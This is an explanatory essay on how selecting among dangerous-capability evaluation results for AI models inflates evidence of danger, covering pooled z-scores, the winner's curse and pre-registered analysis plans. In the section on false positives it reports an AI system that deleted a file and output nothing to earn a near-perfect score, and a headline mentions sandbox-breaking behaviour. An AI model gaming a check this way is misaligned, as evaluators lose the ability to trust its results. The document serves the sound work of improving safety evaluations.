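# Selecting among dangerous-capability evaluations: how it inflates evidence of danger and how to correct for it

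## How a set of dangerous-capability evaluations becomes one verdict

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as attacking computer networks or producing a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and often during its training. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also run them. The tests measure a model's ability, not its intentions. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that even a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous, since it may help a malicious user.

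No single test covers a whole threat, so evaluators use several. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach. The developers define a suite of tasks that represent a kind of misuse, then see whether they can get the model to score highly on them. From here on, a *suite* means all the evaluations run for one threat, whether or not the results are reported.

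Somebody then has to decide what the suite as a whole shows. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes the evaluations, which are structured tests, from the assessment, which adds an analysis of the results and ends in a judgement about the model. If the analyst chooses which results to count after seeing them, chance variation alone can make a harmless model look dangerous.

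### Two evaluations and their alarm lines

The Virology Capabilities Test is a multiple-choice test on virology that includes questions with images. Human experts scored 0.221 on average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 0.58. The test is cheap to run and easy to mark, but it measures knowledge rather than the ability to grow a virus in a laboratory.

In cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the model starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and has to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems. The institute planted no route for it to find. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2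 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The conditions favoured the attacker because nobody was defending the network, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended.

A low score on either test could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluator did not bring it out. *Elicitation* is the prompting, tools and training used to bring out what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing a version of the model with reduced safety restrictions, because a determined attacker may well bypass those restrictions. Anthropic did this for several of its biology tests because the model's refusals would otherwise have lowered the scores.

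An *alarm line* is the score on an evaluation that its designers treat as a sign of danger. Anthropic calls these scores "benchmarks of notable capability" and sets the one for the virology test at the experts' average of 0.221. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls them "alert thresholds". Google may also draw on expert opinion to set them, and it chooses scores that a model should reach before it has the capability of concern. Crossing an alarm line is therefore a warning, and the model may still be some way from the capability itself.

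Several alarm lines are harder to interpret together than one is alone. Anthropic ran four automated tests on tasks relevant to known biological weapons, and Mythos 5.1 was far above the line on the virology test. On two long virology design tasks, it scored 0.81 and 0.87 against a line of 0.80. The fourth test involves designing DNA fragments that slip past DNA-synthesis companies' screening. The model met every criterion for 1 of 10 viruses, while even the lower of the test's two alarm lines is set at all 10. It was therefore above the line on three tests, one of them by only 0.01, and below it on the fourth. Whether that 0.01 is meaningful depends on how much the score would change if Anthropic ran the task again.

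### What hangs on the verdict

To *rule in* a dangerous capability is to conclude that the model has it, and to *rule it out* is to conclude that the model does not. Evaluations may support neither conclusion. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) ruled them in. By then the company had run further evaluations, and experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turn them into a working attack.

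Each announcement affected how the model was developed or released. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of concern. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. At the Critical level it also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them. In August, while the verdict was still only "cannot rule out", OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. It later delayed parts of the model's development and release. By 3 September it was ready to release the model broadly with strengthened protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). In April 2026 Anthropic had gone further with Claude Mythos Preview, deciding against general release and giving the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

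The verdict also affects ordinary users. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocks high-risk security tasks and most biology research tasks and passes the request to a different model (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Organisations that need the less restricted version have to apply for it. If such restrictions rest on a false alarm, biologists and security engineers lose work they could have done with the model. A missed danger could do far more harm. OpenAI's framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Shah and colleagues would typically use a verdict of "no danger" to argue that a model needs no safeguards against the misuse in question.

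Developers do not always use a fixed rule to turn scores into decisions of this size. Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and the commentator thezvi complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that outsiders cannot tell what higher number would have changed Anthropic's biology verdict. Judgement may be unavoidable, but it leaves the analyst free to decide which results deserve weight after seeing them.

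### The statistical terms

Suppose an evaluation has 100 tasks, its alarm line is 50 tasks solved, and a model solves 58. This result is only an estimate of the model's true score, the share it would solve over an endless supply of similar tasks. With 100 fresh tasks it might solve 54, or 61. The *standard error* is the typical size of this variation. For a model that solves half of all such tasks, it is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. A *z-score* is the distance of a result from the alarm line, measured in standard errors. Here it is (58 − 50) / 5 = 1.6.

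The *null hypothesis* is the assumption being tested. Unless stated otherwise, it is that the model's true score on every evaluation is at or below the alarm line, here 50%. A "harmless" model is one for which this is true.

A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. A model exactly on the line would get a z-score of 1.6 or more about 5.5% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.055. (A model below the line would do so less often.) This p-value is one-sided, meaning that only high scores count as extreme, because only high scores point to danger. Many researchers call a result significant when its p-value is under 0.05, so a score of 58 tasks just misses significance. The calculation assumes that the model is harmless, so 0.055 is not the probability that it is harmless.

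A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a result is if the model is dangerous than if it is not. To compute it, the analyst must specify what a dangerous model would score. If a dangerous model would solve 60% of such tasks, it would solve exactly 58 out of 100 with probability 7.42%, while a model on the 50% line would do so with probability 2.23%. The likelihood ratio is about 3.3, which is mild evidence of danger.

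An *e-value* is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. For example, if a harmless model passes a test at most one time in 20, scoring a pass as 20 and a fail as 0 gives an e-value, because a harmless model's average score is at most 20 × 1/20 = 1. Large e-values rarely arise by luck, since a harmless model gets 20 or more at most one time in 20.

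The *pooled score* of several evaluations is the sum of their z-scores divided by the square root of the number of evaluations. Four evaluations with a z-score of 1.0 each have a pooled score of 4 / √4 = 2.0, so four results that are unremarkable individually add up to something that would seldom happen by chance. Dividing by the square root puts the pooled score on the same scale as an ordinary z-score, because chance errors partly cancel and the sum of four z-scores is typically only twice as far from zero as a single one. The formula assumes that the errors are independent. If two evaluations share half their tasks, luck on the shared half counts twice, and the formula overstates the evidence.

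*Subset selection* is choosing, after seeing the results, which evaluations enter the summary. Suppose there are two evaluations and the analyst keeps only the higher result. If the model's true score is exactly at the danger threshold in both, the higher result will be, on average, 0.56 standard errors above the threshold. This is the *winner's curse*, the tendency of the highest of several noisy scores to overstate the true value behind it. *Inflation* is the amount by which selection makes evidence of danger look stronger than it is, which here is the full 0.56 standard errors.

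### Ten results, summed up four ways

The following ten z-scores are invented. Think of them as a suite of ten independent cybersecurity evaluations of one model, each with its own alarm line:

1.6, 1.3, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, −0.1, −0.4, −0.7, −1.1, −1.6

Five of the ten scores are above the line and five are below. Their standard deviation is about 1.06, close to the 1 that chance alone would produce. We would expect roughly these results from a model whose true score is exactly on the line in all ten evaluations.

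An analyst could boil the list down to a single figure in at least four ways.

| Way of summing up | Calculation | Result | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average all ten | 1.0 / 10 | 0.10 | about 0.38 |
| Take the highest | 1.6 | 1.6 | about 0.055 |
| Pool all ten | 1.0 / √10 | 0.32 | about 0.38 |
| Pool the best four | 4.5 / √4 | 2.25 | about 0.012 |

The p-values for the highest score and for the best four are naive, meaning the analyst computed them as if there were no other evaluations to choose from.

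Averaging all ten z-scores and pooling them give the same p-value, because both are the same sum on different scales. The average measures how far the model is above the line, which here is only a tenth of a standard error. The pooled score measures how surprising the results are, and for a given positive average it increases with the number of evaluations. Forty evaluations with an average z-score of 0.5 would have a pooled score of 3.2, which would very rarely occur by chance.

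Taking the highest score is appealing when a single ability is enough to do harm, since an attacker who can break in one way doesn't need nine others. With these numbers, the analyst would report a z-score of 1.6, which is just short of significance.

An analyst can also pool the scores of a chosen subset. The best four results are 1.6, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.7. None is significant by itself, but their pooled score is 2.25, with a naive p-value of about 0.012, or roughly 1 in 80. Dropping the 0.7 or adding the 0.4 would lower the pooled score to 2.19. The best four have the highest pooled score of all 1,023 selections that an analyst could make from ten evaluations, so choosing them for that reason makes the naive p-value overstate the evidence of danger.

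An analyst can end up with those four without cheating. They may all involve finding software flaws, which the analyst comes to see as central to the threat, or the elicitation on some of the others may look weak in hindsight. There are also good reasons to drop an evaluation. Anthropic plans to retire its DNA-screening test because it doubts that the scores reflect whether the designs would work in a laboratory, but it still published the result this time. Mythos 5.1 fell below the line on that test, so without it the remaining results would all have pointed toward danger.

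An analyst who pools all ten results will report nothing unusual, while one who pools only the four strongest will report significant evidence of danger, which may trigger the kind of pauses and restrictions that OpenAI and Anthropic have imposed. Both analysts use the same data from the same model, and both do the arithmetic correctly. The second analyst's p-value of 0.012 would have been right if the evaluators had named those four evaluations before running any. The verdicts differ because the second analyst leaves out six results, and a reader who is given only the four can't tell that the other six exist.

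## Choosing what the combined result should measure

The four summaries of the ten invented results differ partly because they measure different things. An average measures how well the model does across the whole suite, while the highest score measures its best performance on any one evaluation. Evaluators should therefore decide which matters before they start testing.

Evaluators who combine scores must choose whether the result should reflect the total, the lowest score or the highest. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian illustrates these options with a walled city. If the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work, the total matters. If the wall varies in height, the lowest point matters. If the city has several walls, only the highest matters.

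### Average, best route and weakest step

If evaluators want to know whether a model is generally capable at attacking computer networks, the average is the natural summary, because it uses every result and chance errors partly cancel. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses averages to track progress on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8.

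An average is meaningful only when the scores measure the same kind of thing. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, scores a model's hazardous knowledge, its tendency to refuse and the harmfulness of its answers separately, because the three scores have different units and none determines the others. Converting them to z-scores would remove the units, but the average of a knowledge score and a refusal score would still not measure either knowledge or refusal.

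If the question is whether a model can complete at least one route to harm, the combined result should estimate its highest true score on any route, not its average. A model that completes one of ten routes 90% of the time and the other nine never has the same 9% average as a model that completes every route 9% of the time. An attacker who knows which route works would much rather have the first model, whose highest true score is 90%, compared with 9% for the second.

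OpenAI wrote a rule of this kind for its Critical level in cybersecurity. A model can reach the level by finding unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and building working attacks on them without human help. It can also reach it by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

Most routes have several steps, though, and an attacker who relies on the model for all of them needs every one to work. In AISI's 32-step attack, Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average but finished the whole attack in only 3 of 10 attempts. The weakest step limits the chance of finishing, so the minimum score across steps is a better summary than the average. Even the minimum is optimistic. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is the product of the chances at each step, and a model would need to succeed 96.3% of the time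 at each of 32 steps to finish in 30% of attempts. Evaluators can avoid this calculation by testing the whole route at once. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes one suite of short tasks on single skills and another in which the model has to carry an operation from planning to completion and recover from failures on the way.

The following table shows hypothetical true success rates for two models. The threat has two routes with three steps each, and the alarm line for every step is 50%.

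| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of route 1 | 90%, 90%, 10% | 60%, 60%, 60% |
| Steps of route 2 | 90%, 10%, 90% | 10%, 10%, 10% |
| Average of all six steps | 63% | 35% |
| Highest single step | 90% | 60% |
| Weakest step of the better route | 10% | 60% |

Model P looks more dangerous when judged by its average score or its best step, but every route includes a step it nearly always fails. Model Q is mediocre or worse at every step, but it is the only one that scores above the alarm line on all the steps of a route. To find out whether a model can complete a route, an analyst should take the model's lowest step score within each route and then the highest of those scores across routes.

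This changes if the attacker can do some of the work himself. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to fit the scoring to the threat. Completing the whole task matters for a model acting alone, while success on separate sub-tasks is more informative about a model that helps a person. For example, the paper leaves general programming and outside reconnaissance off the list of critical capabilities for a software developer who attacks the infrastructure he works on, because he hardly needs help with them. If an attacker can reliably do any one step in the table, he would complete a route 81% of the time with Model P and only 36% with Model Q, so Model P is the more dangerous one for him to have.

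Which evaluation has the highest result also depends on whether results are measured in percentage points or z-scores. An evaluation with 2,500 tasks has a standard error of 1 percentage point near the 50% line, so a score of 52% has a z-score of 2.0. That is higher than the 1.6 for the earlier score of 58 out of 100 tasks. Picking the highest z-score selects the evaluation whose score is most clearly above its line, though it may be only slightly above. Someone looking for the most dangerous capability should compare how far the scores are above their lines, and use the standard errors to judge how far to trust them.

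### How the choice affects errors

Drug regulators have dealt with the same choice for years. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) covers trials that measure several outcomes. A burn treatment might count as effective if it either speeds healing or reduces scarring. A migraine drug may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. Heart trials often combine deaths, heart attacks and strokes into a single outcome.

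These rules fail in different ways. If any one success is enough, every extra outcome adds another chance of a false positive. With ten independent outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of a false positive, a useless drug would appear to work about 22% of the time. Requiring success on every outcome removes that problem but makes real effects easier to miss. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting each of two real effects has only a 64% chance of detecting both. Combining the outcomes into one requires only one test, but the result can mislead if the drug mainly affects the least serious outcome. *When to adjust alpha during multiple testing* (Rubin, 2021) recommends demanding stronger evidence from each test when one significant result is enough, but considers this unnecessary when all the tests must succeed.

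The same holds for dangerous-capability evaluations, where a miss can do more harm than a false alarm. If a route has five steps and the evaluators have an 80% chance of detecting the model's ability at each, they will detect all five only 33% of the time. The FDA does not let drug companies loosen the standard for each outcome to make up for this lower chance of detection. Evaluators who worry more about missed dangers could reasonably set lower alarm lines for the steps of a long route, as long as they do so before seeing the scores.

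### Why the highest observed score is too high

When one route is enough, the target is the highest true score. Evaluators only have observed scores, and the winner's curse makes the highest of those too high on average. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) gives a short proof that assumes nothing about the shape of the errors. Let A be the evaluation with the highest true score. The highest observed score is at least as high as A's observed score, because A is one of the candidates. A's observed score equals its true score on average, so on average the highest observed score is at least as high as A's true score.

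van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, shows when the overshoot disappears. It is zero only if the evaluation with the highest true score is certain to come out on top. If several tie for the highest true score, they would all have to tie for the highest observed score every time, which noisy scores don't do. The overshoot is therefore worst when the true scores are close together. For two evaluations with equal true scores it was 0.56 standard errors, or 2.8 points if the standard error is 5 points. If the true scores are instead 50% and 60%, the higher result averages 60.3%, because luck seldom changes the order.

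Someone who repeats the top-scoring evaluation with fresh tasks should therefore expect a lower score. Van Hasselt points out the same kind of disappointment for algorithms.

### Why the highest detected danger can be too low

Besides noise, weak elicitation can cause error, because even the highest result may then be below the truth. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this mathematically. It puts all dangers on one scale of severity, with tests all along it, and estimates how dangerous an AI model is by the highest level at which a test detects a danger. It assumes that tests for anything beyond the AI model's true level never detect a danger, which rules out false positives.

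Under that assumption the estimate can never be too high. It is usually too low, because the tests just below the model's true level sometimes miss. Let k be the detection rate, which measures how sensitive the tests are per level of the scale. For the estimate to fall short by more than s levels, every test in that stretch has to miss, and the probability of this is e^(−ks). Adding up these probabilities over all possible shortfalls gives an average shortfall of (1 − e^(−ky))/k, where y is the model's true level. Unless the true level is very low, this is close to 1/k. With a detection rate of 2, the estimate is on average half a level too low, and with a rate of 0.5 it is about two levels too low. (Bova and colleagues call this a positive bias, although they define bias as the estimate minus the truth, which is negative here.)

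Their simulations show that detecting when a model has crossed the danger threshold depends heavily on testing beyond it. On a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, they compared two sets of tests. One set was four times as sensitive as the other up to level 6, and both were very weak above that. The more sensitive set had about a 10% chance of never detecting that a model had crossed the threshold, compared with 40% for the less sensitive set.

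If false positives never happen, evaluators can safely treat the highest detected level as a lower bound on the danger. Bova and colleagues assume this to keep the mathematics manageable. They concede in a footnote that false positives would push the estimate upward, and later add that real test suites can plausibly produce them. Gekker and colleagues describe two examples. One model passed a hacking challenge by giving the answer without ever opening the file that contained it, apparently because the solution was in its training data. Another AI system, which had to produce output identical to the contents of a file, deleted the file, output nothing and got a nearly perfect score.

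Even rare false positives matter, because a single one at the top of the scale determines the estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's true level is 4 and the detection rate up to that level is 2. Six more tests cover levels 5 to 10, and each has an independent 2% chance of a false positive. The estimate is then only 0.04 levels too low on average, because occasional large overestimates almost offset the frequent small underestimates. Yet about one assessment in nine would report a danger that the model does not have. Whether Bova and colleagues' shortfall or the overshoot from noise is larger depends on how good the elicitation is and how often tests give false positives.

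### Routes fixed in advance and routes found in the results

A suite usually covers more than one way to cause harm. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* explains how the company combines results from such suites. The company tests each capability at several levels of difficulty and sets the model's capability level at the difficulty where its success rate drops to a threshold chosen beforehand, such as 10%. Even a 10% success rate matters, because an attacker who can make ten independent attempts at that rate has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

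Irregular then compares these levels with what an attack would require. Threat modelling (working out who might attack what, and how) produces sets of minimum requirements, each a combination of capabilities sufficient to carry out the threat. A model poses the risk if it meets every requirement in at least one set. This is the same rule as taking the weakest step within each route and the best result across routes. For example, the ability to write targeted phishing emails is not enough on its own to attack a large company's network, but adding even basic knowledge of how to exploit flaws and move between machines increases the risk dramatically.

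How well the rule works depends on where the sets come from. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, drew theirs from real attacks. They analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack by how common and severe they were and how much AI might help. They used incident records and experts' cost estimates to find the stages that are hardest for attackers, called bottlenecks, and then picked evaluations for those stages. Results from earlier models also informed the choice, which does no harm because a lucky score for an old model doesn't make a new model any more likely to get one.

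An analyst could instead look at the new model's results and work backwards to a set of requirements that it meets. If a model's true score is exactly on the alarm line in ten independent evaluations, each result is equally likely to be above or below the line. If the evaluators have fixed one set of four evaluations in advance, the model will be above the line on all four 6% of the time. If they have fixed two sets of four with no evaluation in common, it will be above the line on every evaluation in at least one set 12% of the time. If the analyst may declare any four evaluations to be a route after seeing the scores, the model only has to be above the line on at least four of the ten, which happens 83% of the time. In the ten invented results from earlier, five were above the line, so the analyst would have five such sets to choose from. The analyst could probably find a plausible story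 about an attack for at least one of them.

Fixing the sets in advance can leave out new kinds of attack. Past incidents can't include attacks that only AI makes possible, and OpenAI's definition of Critical explicitly covers novel strategies. Gekker and colleagues think that listing every threat beforehand is often unfeasible and recommend refining the list over time. If the results suggest a new route, evaluators should add it to the plan and test it with fresh tasks, but they should not count the scores that suggested the route as confirmation of it. The exception is when the model has carried out the whole attack under realistic conditions, since that shows directly that the route works.

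### How much the worst case can change a score

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, measured the effect of changing the combining rule while keeping the data fixed. They tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. The items concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control over AI. A higher score means a safer model. They gave each model every item in four altered forms, such as a paraphrase or a follow-up asking it to reconsider, and once more inside a longer scenario with a realistic setting and background documents.

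The average score gives half the weight to the original scenario and half to its four altered forms combined. The worst-case score takes the lowest of the five results for each item and averages these across items. Worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower than average scores. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.7 Flash all had average scores of about 72, but their worst-case scores were 36, 50 and 49.

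These scores describe behaviour more than capability. Emmerson and colleagues say that without the optional weighting for general capability, the score represents a model's propensity for harm. A model can score badly because it tries to help, even if it would be useless to a weapons builder, while a very capable model can score well because it refuses. The study is therefore evidence about combining rules, but not about how large the gap would be for a suite of capability tests.

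A gap of this size could arise from chance alone. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time in each of five conditions, independently and regardless of wording. Its average safety score is 90. The chance that it fails at least once in five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, so its worst-case score is 59. The gap is 31 points even though the model has no weak spot. If the model instead always failed on the same tenth of the items, its worst-case score would also be 90 and there would be no gap.

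The real models seem to be somewhere in between. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 85 on the altered items and 91 in the scenarios. If each item had been pass or fail, with failures independent and equally likely on every item, its worst-case score would have been at most about 47. It was actually 73, which suggests that its failures tend to fall on the same items. To separate how much of the remaining gap comes from wording and how much from luck, evaluators could give the model the same wording five times and take the lowest score. Only a gap larger than the one this repetition produces would be due to the changes in wording and setting.

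Rewriting an item can also change what it tests. Emmerson and colleagues had a person compare 96 rewritten items with the originals, and 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did. Taking the lowest of five scores gives extra weight to marking mistakes and to any version that is unusually hard for the wrong reason.

Whether chance failures should count depends on what evaluators want to know. If a model refuses at random 90% of the time, an attacker who asks five times has a 41% chance of getting at least one answer. So 41% is the right figure if evaluators want to know how often an attacker succeeds within five attempts, but it doesn't show that any particular wording reliably defeats the model's refusals. Evaluators who plan to use a worst case therefore have to state the number of attempts.

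### What to fix before testing

Gekker and colleagues want evaluators to agree on alarm lines while designing the evaluations, rather than debate them after seeing the results. The exact line matters most when a score is close to it. Anthropic's score of 0.81, mentioned earlier, was above the line of 0.80 but would have been below a line of 0.82. The FDA goes further and wants drug companies to specify all outcomes, patient groups and analyses in advance, and not to change the plan once they know which patients received the drug.

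For a suite of ten cybersecurity evaluations, a plan could be as short as this:

- The suite consists of these ten evaluations, with 100 tasks each and the same tools and time limits throughout. All ten count as part of the suite even if some are never finished.
- The alarm line is 50% on each evaluation. A score has to be at least two standard errors above the line to count as crossing it.
- Evaluations 1 to 3 make up one route and evaluations 4 to 6 another. The model has a dangerous capability if it crosses the line on every evaluation in either route. The other four measure general progress, and the evaluators will average them separately.
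- The evaluators will exclude a task only if the software breaks or the model gets the answer without doing the work. Someone who does not know the overall scores will decide.

The numbers are invented, and other choices could be just as sensible. A team that mainly worries about missing a danger might count any score above the line as a crossing and accept more false alarms.

The rule on exclusions is easy to apply unevenly. Evaluators who look for broken software only when the model fails will mostly remove failures, which raises the scores, while looking for memorised answers only when it passes lowers them. They have to check passes and failures equally closely, or check a random sample of both. Gekker and colleagues also recommend including evaluations that partly overlap, so that a failure on one will expose a lucky pass on another. This only works if the plan specifies what happens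 when the two disagree, because otherwise the analyst can keep the pass.

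## How choosing the best subset inflates a pooled score

Pooling all ten invented results gave a score of 0.32, and pooling only the best four gave 2.25. How much an analyst can raise the pooled score by choosing results depends mainly on how many evaluations there are to choose from.

### Ten comparisons instead of 1,023

Each evaluation can be either included in the summary or left out, so M evaluations have 2^M subsets, or 2^M − 1 without the empty one. That makes 1,023 subsets for ten evaluations, more than a million for twenty and more than a billion for thirty.

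Finding the best of them takes almost no effort. Suppose the subset must have exactly four members. Its pooled score is then the sum of four z-scores divided by 2, whichever four they are, so the best subset is the one with the largest sum. That is simply the top four on the sorted list. The same holds for every other size, which leaves only ten candidates, one for each size. The first five are:

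| Size | Subsets of this size | Sum of the top scores | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.6 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 45 | 2.9 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 120 | 3.8 | 2.19 |
| 4 | 210 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 252 | 4.9 | 2.19 |

From size six onwards the pooled score falls steadily, from 1.96 to the 0.32 for all ten.

The pooled score peaks at four scores because the fifth is too low to raise it. Adding a score z to k scores with sum S raises the pooled score only if (S + z)/√(k + 1) is greater than S/√k. So z must be greater than S × (√(1 + 1/k) − 1), which is roughly half the average of the scores already chosen. The top three scores average 1.27, and the fourth, at 0.7, exceeds the resulting threshold of 0.59. With four scores in the subset, the threshold is 0.53, and the fifth score is only 0.4.

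*Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (McFowland, Somanchi and Neill, 2018) gives a general theorem of this kind, which also covers unequal weights. If some evaluations have more tasks than others, an analyst may want to weight each z-score by the square root of its number of tasks. If single tasks are equally noisy, the analyst then sorts the evaluations by their distance above the alarm line in percentage points, and the rest of the argument stays the same.

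Because of this shortcut, people can search all the subsets without noticing. An analyst who ranks the results from strongest to weakest and stops where they no longer look impressive has compared only a handful of cut-off points, but one of them gives the best of all 1,023 subsets.

### How high the best subset scores by luck

Now suppose that a model's true score is exactly on the alarm line in M independent evaluations. Its z-scores then follow the standard normal distribution. Write φ(t) for the height of the normal curve at t and Φ(t) for the probability of a score below t. An analyst who keeps every score above some cut-off t gets the following, on average, if M is large:

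1. The share of evaluations above the cut-off is 1 − Φ(t), so the analyst keeps about M(1 − Φ(t)) of them.
2. The average of the scores kept is φ(t)/(1 − Φ(t)), a standard result for the upper part of a normal distribution.
3. Multiplying the two gives the sum of the scores kept, which is Mφ(t).
4. Dividing this sum by the square root of the number kept gives the pooled score, √M · φ(t)/√(1 − Φ(t)).

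Raising the cut-off increases the average z-score of the results kept but leaves fewer of them to pool. The pooled score is highest, at about 0.64√M, when the cut-off is about 0.61. The analyst then keeps about 27% of the evaluations, and their average z-score is 1.22. The cut-off is half this average, in line with the rule for adding scores to the sorted list.

The true pooled score of this model is zero for any subset, so the whole of 0.64√M is inflation. Here it is next to the inflation from reporting only the highest single result:

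| Evaluations (M) | Evaluations kept | Expected highest single z-score | Expected pooled score of the best subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 20 | about 5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 50 | about 14 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 100 | about 27 | 2.5 | 6.4 |

The invented suite's 2.25 is therefore close to what an analyst could expect from searching ten results of pure noise for the best subset. With 100 evaluations of a harmless model, the analyst could expect to report a pooled score of 6.4. Without selection, a score that high would occur about once in ten billion suites.

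The derivation assumes many evaluations, so its figure of 2.0 for ten evaluations needs a check. The top three of ten normal scores have an average pooled score of 1.85, and choosing the subset's size as well can't lower that average. No subset's pooled score can exceed the square root of the summed squares of the positive z-scores, which averages 2.09. The true average therefore lies between 1.85 and 2.09, and 2.0 is a good approximation.

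An analyst can get most of this inflation without finding the very best subset. Keeping every result above the alarm line (a cut-off of zero) gives a pooled score of 0.56√M, and a cut-off of 1 gives 0.61√M. Announcing in advance that exactly four of ten evaluations will count does little to reduce the inflation if the analyst may still pick which four, because the top four have an average pooled score of 1.79.

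Milder selection still inflates the pooled score, but by less. Leaving out only the lowest of ten results raises the expected pooled score from zero to 0.51, and leaving out the lowest two raises it to 0.90. Evaluators who retire an evaluation just after a low score can therefore inflate the pooled score even if they report everything else.

Choosing the best subset can also make a model that is well below the alarm line appear to be above it. Suppose the model's true score is one standard error below the line in each of 100 evaluations. Pooling all 100 would give a score of −10 on average, but the best subset would contain about seven evaluations and have a pooled score of about 2.4. A reader who saw only those seven would conclude that the model is probably above the line.

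### Why a combination inflates more than a single winner

Doubling a suite from 50 evaluations to 100 raises the expected highest score by only 0.26, because higher scores are increasingly rare by chance. It raises the best subset's pooled score by 1.9, because that subset consists of fairly common scores. A suite of 100 contains about 27 scores above 0.61, twice as many as a suite of 50.

Pooling then makes this ordinary luck look extraordinary. Dividing the sum by the square root of the number of results is right only if positive and negative errors partly cancel, and selection removes the negative ones. The errors of 27 chosen results add up to 27 × 1.22, or about 33, and dividing by √27 still leaves 6.4. Dividing by 27 would give the average, 1.22, which is also too high but doesn't grow with the size of the suite.

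Ten evaluations can form 1,023 subsets, and the best subset's pooled z-score averages 2.0. This is lower than the average of about 3.2 for the highest of 1,023 independent z-scores, because the subsets overlap. Two groups of four that share three evaluations, for example, have nearly the same pooled score, so the second adds little chance of a lucky result.

This also suggests that evaluators can limit the inflation by restricting which subsets they can choose. If, before testing, they name three groups that share no evaluations, and then report the group with the highest pooled score, the expected inflation is 0.85. If they order ten evaluations by difficulty and allow only runs of consecutive evaluations, 55 of the 1,023 possible subsets remain.

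### What the literature on subset scanning adds

Statisticians use subset scanning, the search for the most unusual part of a dataset, to look for disease outbreaks, traffic jams and genes that affect several illnesses. Some of their results confirm the figures above.

Chitra, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying and Reducing Bias in Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Structured Anomalies*, study data in which most points are noise and a hidden group has a higher average. The standard method picks the subset with the highest pooled score. They show that if every subset is allowed, that subset is all the points above some cut-off t. Their formula for its score includes the share of points in the hidden group, and setting that share to zero leaves √M · φ(t)/√(1 − Φ(t)).

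McFowland and colleagues get the same result for a different problem, finding the participants in a randomised experiment whom a treatment affects most. If the treatment does nothing and there are M types of participant, the highest-scoring combination of types has a score of about 0.202M. Their score is half the square of a pooled score, so the pooled score is √(2 × 0.202M), or about 0.64√M.

Both results are for large M. *Using Importance Sampling to Estimate p-values in All-Subset Meta-Analysis* (Anyaso-Samuel, Luong and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations for a suite of ten. The simulations examine ASSET, a method that geneticists use to find out whether a genetic variant affects several traits. ASSET pools every possible subset of studies and takes the strongest result. With ten studies and no real effect in any, the best pooled score was above 3.63 or below −3.63 3.1% of the time.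 A pooled score without selection would be that extreme only 0.03% of the time.

These simulations also test the derivation, which gives the best subset's score an average of 0.64√M and a standard deviation of about 0.72. If the score followed a normal curve with an average of 2.0, it would fall beyond 3.63 in about 2.5% of cases, counting both directions. The simulated rate is 3.1%, so very high scores are somewhat more common than the normal curve implies.

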